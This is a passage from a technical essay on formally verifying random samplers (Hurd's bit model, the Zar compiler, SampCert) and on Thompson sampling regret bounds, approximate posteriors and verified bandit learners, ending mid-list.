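A pGCL program can contain a choice such as `[2/3]`, but a computer only supplies random bits. Code must turn those bits into a choice with probability 2/3, and a mistake there changes the agent's policy even if every proof about the program text is correct. Since the early 2000s, researchers have verified this code too, so the only random step their proofs assume is a fair coin flip.

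### Programs as functions of a bit sequence

*Formal verification of probabilistic algorithms* (Hurd, 2003), a thesis submitted in December 2001, treats a randomized program as a deterministic function with one extra input, an infinite sequence of independent fair bits. In this random bit model, the function removes bits from the front of the sequence as it needs them and returns its result together with the unused bits, which the next part of the program uses.

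In this model, a probability is the measure of a set of bit sequences. The sequences that begin with a given string of n bits have measure 2^−n. In *Verifying Probabilistic Programs using the HOL Theorem Prover*, Hurd used a standard theorem of measure theory to extend this measure to a much larger family of sets. The four-worlds program takes action 1 on sequences that begin with 00 or 01, then on those that begin with 1100 or 1101, and so on. Their total measure is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + …, or 2/3.

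An agent that makes many decisions also needs fresh randomness for each one. Hurd's *Verification of the Miller-Rabin Probabilistic Primality Test* reports a theorem that if a program uses only the model's basic operations, its result is independent of the bits it leaves for later use. The converse is false, because a program can report whether the first two bits are equal but remove only the first. Its result is independent of the remaining bits, even though it has read one of them.

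The main example in that talk, the Miller–Rabin test, uses random numbers to check whether a number n is prime. Hurd proved that if n is prime, the program returns "prime" on every bit sequence, and that if n is composite, t rounds of the test return "composite" with probability at least 1 − 2^−t. Only the second guarantee needs fair bits, so a result of "composite" is conclusive even if the random source is poor. Hurd used the test with a pseudorandom generator to prove inside HOL that particular numbers are composite. Similarly, a proof that an agent never takes a forbidden action can cover every bit sequence, but a proof that it takes action 1 with probability 2/3 has to assume something about the bits.

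Textbook versions of the test draw a number uniformly from 0 to n − 1. A program that uses fair bits and always terminates can't do this unless n is a power of 2, so Hurd's version draws from an approximately uniform distribution. To run the program outside HOL, Hurd (2003) translated it by hand into the programming language ML, but no theorem shows that the translation is correct. *Verifying the Fisher-Yates Shuffle Algorithm in Dafny* (2025) still uses Hurd's model to verify a program that puts a list in random order.

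### The fewest flips for a given distribution

In 1976, Donald Knuth and Andrew Yao worked out how to sample any discrete distribution with the fewest fair coin flips on average. If two k-bit strings of flips lead to the same outcome, replacing them with one string of k − 1 bits keeps the probability the same and saves a flip. An optimal sampler therefore has at most one string of each length for each outcome, and the lengths are the positions of the 1s in the outcome's probability written in binary.

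In binary, 2/3 is 0.101010… and 1/3 is 0.010101…. The best sampler for the four-worlds agent's action can therefore stop with action 1 after 1, 3, 5, … flips and with action 2 after 2, 4, 6, … flips. Exactly one sequence of flips ends at each length, so the average is 1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + …, or 2 flips. The four-worlds program, which draws two bits and rejects one result in four, averages 8/3 flips. It reads a second bit to separate worlds 0 and 1 even though both lead to action 1.

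The extra two-thirds of a flip is necessary if a planner needs to know which world it drew. Drawing one of three equally likely worlds takes 8/3 flips on average even in an optimal sampler, so the four-worlds program is optimal for that task. In general, the optimal average is at least the entropy of the distribution, a standard measure of its uncertainty in bits, and exceeds it by at most 2. The entropy is about 0.92 bits for the action and 1.58 for the world.

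Starting over after a rejection can waste randomness. The Fast Dice Roller avoids this by keeping a number c that is uniform between 0 and v − 1. Each flip doubles v. Once v reaches n, the program returns c if it is below n, and otherwise subtracts n from both c and v and continues. For five worlds this takes 3.6 flips on average, which is optimal, compared with 4.8 for drawing three bits and starting over after each rejection. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (2025) proves the algorithm correct for every n, whereas a probabilistic model checker can only handle finitely many values of n.

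### Zar: a verified compiler for conditioned programs

Verifying samplers one at a time doesn't help much with an agent whose posterior changes with every observation. In *Formally Verified Samplers from Probabilistic Programs with Loops and Conditioning* (2022), Bagnall, Stewart and Banerjee instead proved a compiler correct in Coq. The compiler, Zar, takes a pGCL program with `observe` statements and no demonic choice, and produces a sampler that needs only fair bits.

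Zar starts by turning the program into a choice-fix tree. A leaf of this tree holds a final state, a fail node marks a violated observation, a choice node branches with a stated probability, and a fix node represents a loop. For the four-worlds specification with `observe world ≠ 3`, the tree is

```
choice 1/2
    b1 = 0:  choice 1/2
                 b2 = 0:  leaf, world 0, action 1
                 b2 = 1:  leaf, world 1, action 1
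    b1 = 1:  choice 1/2
                 b2 = 0:  leaf, world 2, action 2
                 b2 = 1:  fail
```

Trees have their own version of the conditional pre-expectation, and a theorem states that it always equals that of the source program.

The compiler then removes biased choices. To replace a choice that takes its first branch with probability a/d, it finds the smallest m for which 2^m is at least d and builds a tree of m fair flips. It assigns the first a of the 2^m endings to the first branch and the next d − a to the second, and makes the rest loop back to retry. For a probability of 2/3, two of the four endings go to the first branch, one goes to the second, and one loops back. Bagnall and colleagues proved that this step preserves the tree's meaning and leaves only fair choices.

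The tree is still a finite description of a process that may run forever. Zar unfolds it into an interaction tree, a possibly infinite structure that at each point returns a result, takes a silent step or reads a bit from its environment. A failed observation sends the sampler back to the beginning, as in the restart transformation of the previous section. Coq's induction doesn't apply directly to infinite trees, so the proof treats each one as the limit of finite approximations. The resulting theorem covers the whole pipeline. Any expectation f has the same conditional average under the compiled sampler as under the source program, provided the observations are not contradictory.

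Finally, Coq extracts the sampler to OCaml, and a short handwritten driver supplies the random bits. A Python package wraps the extracted samplers for uniform draws.

Zar handles only discrete distributions, programs that terminate with probability 1, and probabilities written as fractions. It gives no guarantee about running time, memory or the number of random bits used. It also doesn't check that the source program describes the right posterior, although a proof of that in the conditional logic can be combined with the compiler theorem.

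### The equidistribution theorem

Bagnall and colleagues also wanted a theorem about the samples a user would actually see. They feed the sampler a series of bit sequences, one per sample, and let Q be any property of the final state. If the bit sequences are uniformly distributed, then as n grows

```
(number of the first n samples that satisfy Q) / n   →   cwp(C, Q)
```

where C is the source program. For the four-worlds agent, the proportion of samples with action 1 tends to 2/3.

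No series can satisfy the assumption as printed, which requires the correct long-run proportion in every countable union of sets of the form "all sequences that begin with this string". Take the first 3 bits of the first sequence, the first 4 of the second, the first 5 of the third, and so on. The sequences that begin with one of these strings have total measure at most 1/4, but they include every member of the series. The definition works if it covers only unions whose strings an algorithm can list. The name Bagnall and colleagues use for these sets usually implies this restriction, and with it they are right that almost all series qualify. The theorem needs the correct proportion only in the set of bit sequences that lead to Q. For independent fair bits, the law of large numbers gives that proportion with probability 1.

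Correct proportions are a weaker guarantee than independent samples. An agent that repeated the actions 1, 1, 2 forever would have the right proportions but be completely predictable. A designer can rule this out because the compiler theorem gives the distribution of a single draw from fair bits, and separate draws use separate bits.

### Measured cost

Bagnall and colleagues ran each compiled program 100,000 times. A six-sided die used 3.66 bits per roll, which matches the Knuth–Yao minimum of 11/3. A 10,000-sided die used 15.62, against an entropy of 13.29. They also compared a 200-sided die with two unverified samplers, FLDR and OPTAS:

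| Sampler | Average bits per roll | Time for 100,000 rolls |
|---|---|---|
| Zar, in OCaml | 9.0 | 105 ms |
| Zar, in Python | 9.01 | 292 ms |
| FLDR, in C | 9.01 | 6 ms |
| FLDR, in Python | 9.0 | 290 ms |
| OPTAS, in C | 8.55 | 5 ms |
| OPTAS, in Python | 8.55 | 330 ms |

In Python, the verified sampler is about as fast as the others, but the C versions are roughly twenty times faster than Zar's OCaml code. A roll takes about a microsecond, so the difference would matter for few agents.

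Compiled programs can use more random bits than necessary to flip biased coins. One test program flips two coins with bias 2/3 until they differ, which takes 4.5 biased flips on average, and it used an average of 12.0 random bits. That is 8/3 bits per flip instead of the optimal 2, so the compiled coin seems to pick one of three equally likely numbers and then convert it to heads or tails.

Conditioning uses far more random bits, because the sampler restarts after every failed observation. In a simulated race, a tortoise gets a random head start and a hare catches up in occasional jumps. Sampling the head start took an average of 194 bits with no evidence, 597 given that the race lasted at least 10 steps, and 1,377 given at least 20.

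### SampCert and exact noise

Verified samplers were first used at large scale in differential privacy, because faulty noise there can expose personal data. Mironov's attack on floating-point samplers had already shown this. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) presents SampCert, a library of more than 12,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Lean. It contains a general definition of privacy that users can adapt, methods for building private algorithms from smaller ones, and verified samplers for whole-number versions of the Laplace and Gaussian distributions.

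Exact sampling from these distributions looks difficult because their probabilities involve powers of e, which are irrational. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* showed how to do it with fractions alone, and Bagnall and colleagues wrote the algorithms as Zar programs. The basic step is a coin that lands heads with probability e^−γ, for a fraction γ between 0 and 1:

```
k := 0
while a coin with bias γ/(k + 1) gives heads do k := k + 1
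answer heads if k is even, otherwise tails
```

The loop completes at least j passes with probability γ^j/j!. The probability that the number of completed passes, k, is even is therefore 1 − γ + γ²/2! − γ³/3! + …, which is the series for e^−γ. With γ = 1/2, the compiled coin used 2.54 random bits on average.

The Laplace sampler combines such coins. For a scale of t, it draws u uniformly from 0 to t − 1 and keeps it with probability e^−(u/t). It then counts how many times in a row a coin of bias 1/e lands heads, adds t times that count to u, and picks a random sign. It starts again if the result is "minus zero", because otherwise 0 would be counted twice. The Gaussian sampler draws a Laplace value z and accepts it with a probability chosen so that the accepted values follow a Gaussian distribution. In Zar, a Gaussian draw used about 27 random bits with standard deviation 1 and about 44 with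 standard deviation 5.

The same coin gives an exact sampler for agents that choose each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The program picks an action uniformly at random and accepts it with probability e^−(m − s), where s is the action's score and m is the highest score. Otherwise it starts again. There is no rounding error if the scores are fractions.

SampCert also has to prove that the noise protects privacy. Gaussian noise can't satisfy a pure ratio bound, because if the true answer changes from 0 to 1, the probability of an output z changes by a factor of e^((2z − 1)/(2σ²)), which grows without limit as z increases. The library therefore proves zero-concentrated differential privacy, which limits the Rényi divergence between the two output distributions. This requires comparing sums of Gaussian weights over the whole numbers when the Gaussian's centre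 is not a whole number. The standard tool for such sums is the Poisson summation formula, which SampCert takes from Lean's mathematical library.

Developers can extract the samplers from Lean and deploy them directly. According to the *SampCert* page on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy service uses the library. Exact sampling is therefore practical in a commercial product, although this product adds noise to database answers and doesn't choose actions.

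### Real numbers, one bit at a time

A Thompson sampler often draws success rates that can be any number between 0 and 1, which neither Zar nor SampCert covers. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic*, verified programs that draw such numbers exactly by postponing most of the computation. Their uniform sampler returns an empty list. When another part of the program needs the number's first N binary digits, the sampler flips coins for any missing digits and stores them, so later requests return the same digits.

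To compare two such numbers, a program reads their digits in order until they differ. Each pair of digits differs with probability 1/2, so this takes four bits on average. Liu and colleagues use the comparison in their introductory example, which returns the larger of two uniform numbers, and prove that the result has probability density 2x. That density is the posterior for a treatment's success rate after one success in one trial, starting from a uniform prior. A Thompson sampler could compare the larger number with a third uniform number for an untried treatment, choosing the tried one with probability exactly 2/3, like Thompson's box but without floating-point rounding.

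The proof is difficult because a real number has infinitely many digits and the program has drawn none of them when the sampler returns. But a run of k steps can read at most k digits, so it is enough to fix finitely many digits in advance and prove the result for every k. Liu and colleagues also verified exact Gaussian and Laplace samplers and a library for arithmetic on the results. They assumed two standard facts about integrals that their mathematical library lacked. Their logic bounds the probability of a wrong result but doesn't prove termination, so proving that a sampler's distribution is exact also requires showing that the sampler terminates with probability 1.

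### Pseudorandom generators

All these theorems assume fair, independent bits, but most software uses a pseudorandom generator. Zar's tests, for instance, used the one in OCaml's standard library. Karayel (2024), in *Derandomization with pseudorandomness*, describes such generators as functions that turn a short sequence of seed bits into a much longer one.

A generator can't make the theorems literally true. With an s-bit seed it has at most 2^s possible outputs, so the probability of every event is a whole number divided by 2^s. If the seed has 32 bits and the specification gives an action a probability of one in a trillion, the program either never takes the action or takes it at least 230 times too often. A longer seed fixes this for one decision but not for a long history. If an agent with a 128-bit seed makes 200 fair two-way choices, only 2^128 of the 2^200 possible histories can occur,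 and the total variation distance from the specification is almost 1. Generators also don't satisfy the assumption of the equidistribution theorem, even in its corrected form, because an algorithm can list a generator's outputs and so construct a set of small measure that contains them all.

Cryptographers use a different standard, under which a generator is secure if no program with a realistic running time can distinguish its output from fair bits with an advantage above some tiny δ. If the agent, its environment and a check for some harmful event all run fast enough, together they form such a program, so the probability of the event under the generator is within δ of its probability under fair bits. With δ at 2^−100 and a largest cost of one billion, this additive error raises the expected cost by less than 10^−21. But the security of practical generators is a conjecture, and ordinary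 library generators usually aren't designed for it.

### Compilers, drivers and timing

According to Bagnall and colleagues, a user of Zar must trust Coq's proof checker, the OCaml compiler and runtime, the extraction mechanism, the driver, and the definitions of the conditional logic and equidistribution. The proofs also add several axioms to Coq's logic. A mistake in the driver could undo the guarantee. For example, a driver that supplied each bit twice would bring back the copied-bit fault, which makes the four-worlds agent always take action 1.

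In the random bit model, a sampler is a deterministic function of its bits, so a compiler that preserves the result for every bit sequence also preserves every probability. An ordinary verified compiler can therefore compile samplers correctly. Cryptographic software may also need its compiler to preserve a security property, and *KEM-IND-CCA-Preserving Compilation of Jasmin's ML-KEM* (2025) concerns compilation that does so for an encryption scheme.

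None of the distribution theorems covers timing. A designer with a deadline can use the bounded four-worlds program. With a limit of 20 passes, its probabilities are off by less than one in a trillion.

Like the r sampler, the optimal two-flip sampler reveals its action through its running time. A compiler that merges endings with the same outcome saves flips but can introduce this leak into a program that didn't have it, even though every theorem about the distribution still holds. The Laplace sampler above has a similar leak because larger values take more coin flips. Anyone who can time it learns something about the size of the noise, which must stay secret for the privacy proof to apply.

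### Whether testing would be enough

Testing a sampler by running it many times is much easier than verifying it, and may well be enough for an agent with two actions and only a few possible histories. Testing becomes harder as the number of outcomes grows. After 100,000 rolls, the observed frequencies of Zar's 10,000-sided die were still at total variation distance 0.124 from uniform. A perfect die would give about 0.125 after the same number of rolls, because each face would come up only about ten times.

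Counting coincidences works better. Suppose a specification makes n actions equally likely. Two independent runs agree with probability 1/n if the sampler is correct. If its total variation distance from uniform is ε, they agree with probability at least (1 + 4ε²)/n. Among N runs there are about N²/2 pairs, so a correct sampler gives about N²/(2n) coincidences, with a standard deviation of N/√(2n). The faulty one gives at least 2N²ε²/n more. For a one-in-twenty chance of error either way, the excess has to be about 3.3 standard deviations, which requires

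```
N  ≈  1.2 · √n / ε²
```

Statisticians have shown that on the order of √n/ε² samples are enough to test a sampler against any known distribution over n outcomes, and that no test can improve on this rate for the uniform distribution. But such a test only separates a perfect sampler from one that is off by at least ε, and may reject a sampler with a small, acceptable error. Reliably accepting samplers with small errors as well takes a number of samples almost proportional to n.

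A ratio bound on a rare action is even harder to test. If the specification gives an action probability p, a tester needs enough runs to expect about 17 occurrences at that probability to rule out 2p. To rule out 1.01p, the tester needs enough runs to expect about 110,000.

| Fault to rule out | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Total variation 0.01, with 10,000 equally likely actions | 1.2 million |
| Total variation 0.01, with a million equally likely actions | 12 million |
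| A one-in-a-million action that is twice as likely as specified | 17 million |
| A one-in-a-billion action that is twice as likely as specified | 17 billion |
| A one-in-a-million action that is 1% more likely than specified | 110 billion |

At a thousand runs per second, 17 billion runs take more than six months and check only one action in one history. No fixed number of runs can establish a ratio bound for all actions if some may be arbitrarily rare. For example, if an action's specified probability is 1/(1000N) and its actual probability is ten times as high, more than 99% of test campaigns with N runs would not include the action. A proof of the bound covers these rare actions too.

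Some errors are too small to detect by testing, but also too small for most designers to care about. If a programmer draws a 32-bit number and takes the remainder after division by 3, the four-worlds agent takes action 1 too often by less than one in ten billion. Detecting this bias would take about 4 × 10^20 runs. The argument for proof is strongest when a rare action could do great harm or when an opponent can exploit a small bias many times.

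Testing is still useful for the parts that the proofs assume are correct, where mistakes are often large. For example, a few dozen runs would almost certainly expose the driver that supplies each bit twice, because a correct four-worlds agent has only about a 4% chance of taking action 1 eight times in a row.

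## 2012–2026: Thompson sampling, from regret theorems to running code

The regret theorems for Thompson sampling assume that the agent chooses each action with exactly the posterior probability that it is the best one. A running program can violate this assumption in two ways. Its sampler may be slightly inexact, which usually reduces reward only slightly and takes only a few more random bits to fix. It may also sample from an approximate posterior, and even an approximation that seems accurate can prevent the agent from ever finding the best action.

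### Regret bounds for exact Thompson sampling

Most of the theorems concern bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of K actions and sees only the reward of the action it takes. Its choices don't affect the rewards available later. Leike and colleagues credit papers from 2011 and 2012 with proving that Thompson sampling attains optimal regret in bandits, almost eighty years after Thompson proposed the rule.

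Some bounds hold for every fixed set of average rewards. When each reward is 0 or 1 and the agent starts with a uniform prior on each action's success rate, Belomestny and colleagues give a bound of order √(KT ln T) over T rounds. Other theorems bound the Bayesian regret, which averages the regret over the prior. *Leveraging priors on distribution functions for multi-arm bandits* (2025) states one with explicit constants:

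```
Bayesian regret  ≤  σ·√(2K · ln K · T)
```

Here σ measures how noisy the rewards are and can be set to 1/2 if the rewards lie between 0 and 1. For two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 83, or less than 0.01 per round.

This bound grows with the number of actions, but one action's reward can provide information about related actions. When each action's average reward is a linear function of n unknown numbers, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling with Infinite Action Spaces* (2025) gives a bound of order n√(T log T), even with infinitely many actions.

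### The probability-matching step

The proof of the Bayesian bound shows where the exact action probabilities matter. Let A be the action the agent takes and A* the best action, which the agent doesn't know. Given the history so far, A and A* have the same distribution, because Thompson sampling takes each action with the posterior probability that it is the best. This property is called probability matching. If R(a) is the reward that action a would give, the expected regret in one round is

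```
   Σ P(A* = a)·E[R(a) | A* = a]  −  Σ P(A = a)·E[R(a)]
=  Σ P(A* = a)·( E[R(a) | A* = a] − E[R(a)] )
```

where the sums run over the actions. The second line uses probability matching to replace P(A = a) with P(A* = a). A term is now large only if learning that a is the best action would greatly raise the agent's estimate of a's reward. In that case a's reward is also good evidence about which action is best, and the agent is likely enough to take a and see it. So the agent learns a lot in any round where its expected regret is high.

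Let r be the expected regret in a round and I the average information that the reward gives about A*. The proof shows that r² is at most 2Kσ²·I. The agent starts with at most ln K of uncertainty about A*, measured as entropy with natural logarithms, so the information from all the rounds adds up to at most ln K. The squared regrets therefore add up to at most 2Kσ² ln K on average. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the regrets over T rounds add up to at most σ√(2KT ln K), which is the bound above.

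When the four-worlds agent learns that action 1 is best, that action's expected reward rises from 2/3 to 1. For action 2, the rise is from 1/3 to 1. The regret is therefore 2/3 · 1/3 + 1/3 · 2/3 = 4/9, which is Thompson's 2PQ. The agent can learn which action is best from a single reward, so I is the full entropy, about 0.64. The squared regret is about 0.20, well within the limit.

Probability matching also lets researchers reuse proofs about a deterministic method called UCB, for upper confidence bound. UCB scores each action by its average reward so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, then takes the action with the highest score. For any score U that depends only on the history, U(A) and U(A*) have the same average under Thompson sampling. The expected regret in a round is therefore the average of R(A*) − U(A*) plus the average of U(A) − R(A). If U is a reliable upper bound, the first part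 is at most slightly positive, and the second is about the size of the bonus, which shrinks as the agent gathers data. *Scalable Policy Maximization Under Network Interference* (2025) uses this argument, which it credits to Russo and Van Roy, to turn a regret bound for a UCB-style algorithm into one for Thompson sampling. *Generator-Mediated Bandits* (2025) applies probability matching to agents that act through a generative model.

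### Environments with lasting consequences

Leike and colleagues go beyond bandits to environments where an action can affect everything that follows. They assume only that the true environment belongs to a countable class and has positive prior probability. They prove that the expected gap between the agent's discounted value and the best possible value then tends to 0. They give no rate of convergence and suggest that one is probably impossible for such a broad class.

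Sublinear regret, meaning regret per round that tends to 0, also requires the discounting to be reasonably regular and the environment to be recoverable. In a recoverable environment, an agent that has behaved badly can switch to the best policy and still get almost all the remaining value. Without recoverability, the agent can fall into a trap and lose reward in every later round.

The first theorem holds even in environments with traps, but only because every action in a trap is equally bad and therefore counts as optimal. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent must explore every trap in case it contains something valuable. A perfect implementation of Thompson sampling would do the same.

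Exact Thompson sampling can also explore too much. In another of their examples, action 1 always gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n other actions gives exactly 1, and the rest give 0. Action 1 is never the best, so Thompson sampling never takes it and tries about n/2 of the others before finding the best one. With n = 1,000 and a reward of 0.999 for action 1, Thompson sampling loses about 500 in total reward over 1,000 rounds, compared with 1 for always taking action 1.

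### The four-worlds probabilities from real-valued draws

Thompson samplers for success rates usually draw real numbers. If an action's success rate has a uniform prior, its posterior after S successes and F failures is Beta(S + 1, F + 1). An agent that has tried action 1 once, successfully, and has never tried action 2 therefore compares a draw from Beta(2, 1) with a draw from Beta(1, 1), the uniform distribution. It takes action 1 with probability 2/3, as calculated earlier, just like the four-worlds agent.

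A program that rounds both draws down to k binary digits can choose a different action than the exact draws would only if the rounded numbers are equal. Such ties have probability 2^−k here, because action 2's draw is uniform. If the program always breaks ties in favour of action 2, its probability of choosing action 1 is therefore too low by about half of 2^−k.

Posteriors based on more data are narrower, so their draws tie more often. After 10,000 trials of two actions, at least one action has had at most 5,000 trials, so its posterior density is at most 5,001. The probability of a tie is therefore at most 5,001 times 2^−k. Keeping this bound below one in a million takes 33 digits, compared with 20 in the first example.

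### What sampler error costs

Suppose that after every history the code's action distribution is within total variation distance d of the exact agent's. Over t rounds these errors add up to at most d·t, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the code's expected reward in round t is lower by at most d·t. Adding this up over T rounds gives

```
total loss  ≤  d·(1 + 2 + … + T)  =  d·T(T + 1)/2  ≈  d·T²/2
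```

For T = 10,000 and d = one in a million, the loss is at most about 50 out of a possible 10,000. The bounded four-worlds program reaches this precision with 20 bits, because a limit of ten passes makes the probability of action 1 too high by about one in three million. Every ten extra bits divide the bound by about 1,000.

The bound is nearly exact for some environments. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 1 per round until the agent takes a forbidden action, and nothing from then on. If the exact agent never takes that action and the code takes it with probability d each round, the code loses about dT²/2. An agent that follows each sampled policy for H steps, as Leike and colleagues' agent does, makes fewer draws, so its loss is at most about dT²/(2H), or 0.5 in the same example with H = 100.

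In a bandit, dT²/2 greatly overstates the loss, because a wrong action has no lasting effect on the rewards. The agent loses at most 1 in that round and still updates its posterior correctly on what it sees. The proof in the previous subsection on probability matching needs only two corrections. The code's expected regret in a round can be up to d higher than the exact agent's would be after the same history, and its expected information can be up to d·ln K lower. With these corrections the Bayesian bound becomes

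```
σ·√(2K · ln K · T · (1 + dT))  +  dT
```

For two actions, 10,000 rounds and d equal to one in a million, it rises only from 83.3 to 83.7.

An agent that runs indefinitely must sample with increasing precision. If d is fixed, the agent may take a wrong action with probability d in every round, so its regret can grow in proportion to T. Leike and colleagues prove that two agents' discounted values differ by at most the total variation distance between their future histories. So if the errors from some round onwards add up to at most δ, the code's value from then on is within δ of the exact agent's. The exact agent would still learn to act optimally if it took over from any history the code had produced. Their convergence theorem therefore still holds for the code if the errors of all the draws have a finite sum. An error proportional to 1/t² at round t is small enough, and the sampler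 then needs two more bits each time t doubles.

### When the posterior is approximate

These calculations assume that the program samples from the right posterior. Many programs can only approximate it, and a verified sampler would reproduce the approximation's errors.

Phan, Abbasi-Yadkori and Domke (2019), in *Thompson Sampling with Approximate Inference*, measured these errors with the α-divergence, a family that includes both directions of KL divergence. For a posterior with density p and an approximation with density q, it is

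```
D_α  =  ( 1 − ∫ p^α · q^(1−α) ) / ( α(1 − α) )
```

This divergence becomes the average of ln(q/p) under the approximation as α tends to 0, and the average of ln(p/q) under the posterior as α tends to 1. Many approximation methods try to minimize the first average. Phan and colleagues found that keeping the divergence below a constant in every round does not guarantee sublinear regret, even if the constant is very small and whatever the value of α.

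If α is above 0, the agent can explore too much. Their construction moves some probability from the region where action 1 is better to the region where action 2 is better. Suppose the posterior probability that action 1 is better is almost 1, but the approximation keeps giving action 2 a probability of 0.01. With α = 1, the divergence stays at about ln(1/0.99), or 0.01. If action 2's mean reward is 0.1 lower, the agent loses an average of 0.001 per round forever. Even if it used this approximation for only the first tenth of the rounds and then acted perfectly, its regret would grow in proportion to T.

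If α is below 1, the agent can explore too little. Suppose action 2 is known to have a mean reward of 0.5, while action 1 has a mean reward of either 0.4 or 0.6. The prior gives action 2 a 99% chance of being better. An approximation that rounds this up to certainty has a divergence of about 0.01 with α = 0. The agent then always takes action 2 and learns nothing about action 1, so the posterior never changes and the divergence never grows. If action 1's mean reward is really 0.6, the agent loses an average of 0.1 per round. With exact Thompson sampling, the agent would try action 1 about once in every hundred rounds at first, and would eventually learn that it is better.

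The approximation in this example is within total variation distance 0.01 of the posterior, so a small total variation distance doesn't prevent the failure. A ratio bound rules out this particular error because it requires the code to give positive probability to every action that has positive posterior probability.

Phan and colleagues also simulated both kinds of error. Two actions had average rewards of 0.6 and 0.5, and the prior wrongly favoured the second. One approximation made the posterior's standard deviations 4.5 times their correct size, and the other made them 0.3 times their correct size. Averaged across 1,000 simulations of 100 rounds each, regret was higher with either approximation than with exact Thompson sampling. With the narrow approximation, the algorithm mostly chose the worse action.

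### Forced exploration, ensembles and Langevin sampling

Under-exploration is simple to fix if α is at most 0. In round t, the agent takes a uniformly random action with a small probability, such as 1/t, and otherwise samples from the approximation. These uniformly random actions become rarer over time, but their probabilities sum to infinity, so the agent tries every action infinitely often. Under standard assumptions about the rewards and prior, the posterior then concentrates on the best action. Phan and colleagues prove that regret becomes sublinear, even if the constant bound on the divergence is very large.

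To see why a large limit is enough, let the posterior give all the wrong actions together a probability of p, and let the approximation give them r. With α = 0 and a divergence of at most ε,

```
r  ≤  (ε + ln 2) / ln(1/p)
```

As p tends to 0, r must also tend to 0, but this can be slow. With ε = 2, the approximation may still take wrong actions with probability up to about 0.19 when p is one in a million. The theorem doesn't give a rate for the regret. The remedy doesn't work when α is above 0, because the approximation can then keep choosing wrong actions even after the posterior has settled.

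Ensemble sampling, proposed by Lu and Van Roy in 2017, approximates the posterior with a finite set of models and picks one of them at random in each round. An action that is not the best under any of the models is never taken. If an action has posterior probability 0.1 of being the best, the probability that it is not the best under any of 20 independently drawn models is about 0.12. According to Phan and colleagues, an ensemble whose size grows in proportion to ln T keeps the divergence bounded with high probability in a bandit, but Lu and Van Roy's regret bound still grew linearly with T. Adding forced exploration makes the regret sublinear.

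Langevin sampling instead moves a parameter estimate in small steps towards higher posterior probability, adding random noise to each step. *Rethinking Langevin Thompson Sampling from A Stochastic Approximation Perspective* (2025) proves a regret bound that depends on the gaps between the actions' average rewards, and a worst-case bound. The proof avoids the problem that Phan and colleagues found because the estimates become more accurate as data accumulate. After s trials of an action whose average reward is Δ below the best, the probability that its estimated reward is too high by more than Δ/4 is at most 2·exp(−c·s·Δ²), where c depends on the reward model. These probabilities sum to at most 2/(c·Δ²) over all s, however long the agent runs. For the worst-case bound, the proof treats actions with very small gaps separately. Over T rounds, actions with a gap of at most δ add at most δT to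 the regret, even if the agent takes one of them in every round.

### A verified learner that outputs distributions

The regret theorems above were proved on paper for mathematical algorithms. In *Verified Learning Without Regret*, Merten, Bagnall and Stewart (2018) proved a regret bound in Coq for an executable learner. The learner uses the multiplicative weights method, which starts every action at weight 1. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by 1 − η·c, where c is the action's cost (between −1 and 1) and η is the learning rate (at most 1/2). An action's probability is its share of the total weight. Suppose there are two actions, η is 1/2, and in the first round action 1 costs 0 and action 2 costs 1. The weights become 1 and 1/2, so the learner gives action 1 probability 2/3, the same value as in the four-worlds example.

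The proof follows the total weight. If the learner's expected cost in a round is z, the total is multiplied by 1 − ηz, which is at most e^(−ηz). High expected costs therefore make the total small. But the total is never less than the weight of the action that turns out to be best, which stays fairly large because its costs are low. Comparing the two limits shows that the learner's average cost exceeds the best fixed action's by at most

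```
η  +  ln K / (η·T)
```

The best choice of η makes this 2√(ln K / T). With 1,000 actions, fewer than 20,000 rounds bring it down to 0.0375.

Merten and colleagues connect this theorem to the code by ordinary refinement. The top layer is a short mathematical description of the algorithm, the middle layer is a small programming language with its own semantics, and the bottom layer is an interpreter that uses efficient data structures. They prove that every sequence of action distributions a lower layer can produce is also possible in the layer above. Coq extracts the interpreter to OCaml, and unverified OCaml code handles the messages. The *Verified Multiplicative Weights Update* repository has instructions for building the extracted program.

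The interpreter avoids rounding errors by storing weights as fractions whose denominators are powers of 2. The ideal η is usually irrational, so the interpreter has to use an approximation. A separate lemma shows that this raises the bound only slightly, for example by less than 0.5% when η is 10% above the ideal. Exact arithmetic also uses more memory, since each multiplication can add digits. If every round adds 16 binary digits, a weight can take up to 40 kilobytes after 20,000 rounds.

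The learner sends its whole distribution over actions to the environment, which returns the loss of every action. Ordinary refinement is enough because the learner never draws an action and the distribution is just another output. An agent that must act would also need a verified sampler, such as one compiled by Zar, to draw an action from the distribution. The environment would have to set the losses independently of the draw. Otherwise, with two actions, it could assign a loss of 1 to the chosen action and 0 to the other. The agent would then incur a loss of 1 in every round, while the better fixed action would average at most 1/2.

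Merten and colleagues used the learner for network routing and load balancing. In their routing example, several agents each run the learner, and another theorem bounds their combined expected cost by 5/2 times the optimum plus a small term. For five agents with average regret of at most 0.0375, that term is 0.28. Thompson sampling is mainly used in the bandit setting, where an agent learns only the cost of the action it took. Merten and colleagues leave that setting to future work.

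### Bandit algorithms in Lean

In *Bandit algorithms in Lean*, Degenne and Rauber formalized the bandit setting. Their project, LeanBandits, defines algorithms and environments as rules that give a distribution for the next action or reward after each history. They prove that an algorithm and an environment together determine a unique distribution over complete histories. Their main results are regret bounds for UCB and for Explore-Then-Commit, which tries each action a fixed number of times and then keeps taking the one with the highest average reward.

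The project has since become part of a larger library, Lean Machine Learning. In April 2026, the library's list of main results still contained only these two regret bounds, both for algorithms that choose each action deterministically from the history. The library's definition of an algorithm also allows randomized actions, so it could express Thompson sampling.

These proofs concern real numbers, while programs usually run on floating-point numbers, which don't obey ordinary algebra. Lean Machine Learning's *Practical Algorithms* makes three proposals for connecting them:

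- A tool could translate the real-number algorithm into a floating-point one automatically. The theorems would not apply to the translated program, but any difference between the two would come from the translation and not from a programmer rewriting the algorithm.
- The algorithm could be written once for any kind of number that supports the operations it needs, such as addition, square roots and logarithms. Lean could run it with floating-point numbers, but the theorems would still cover only real numbers.
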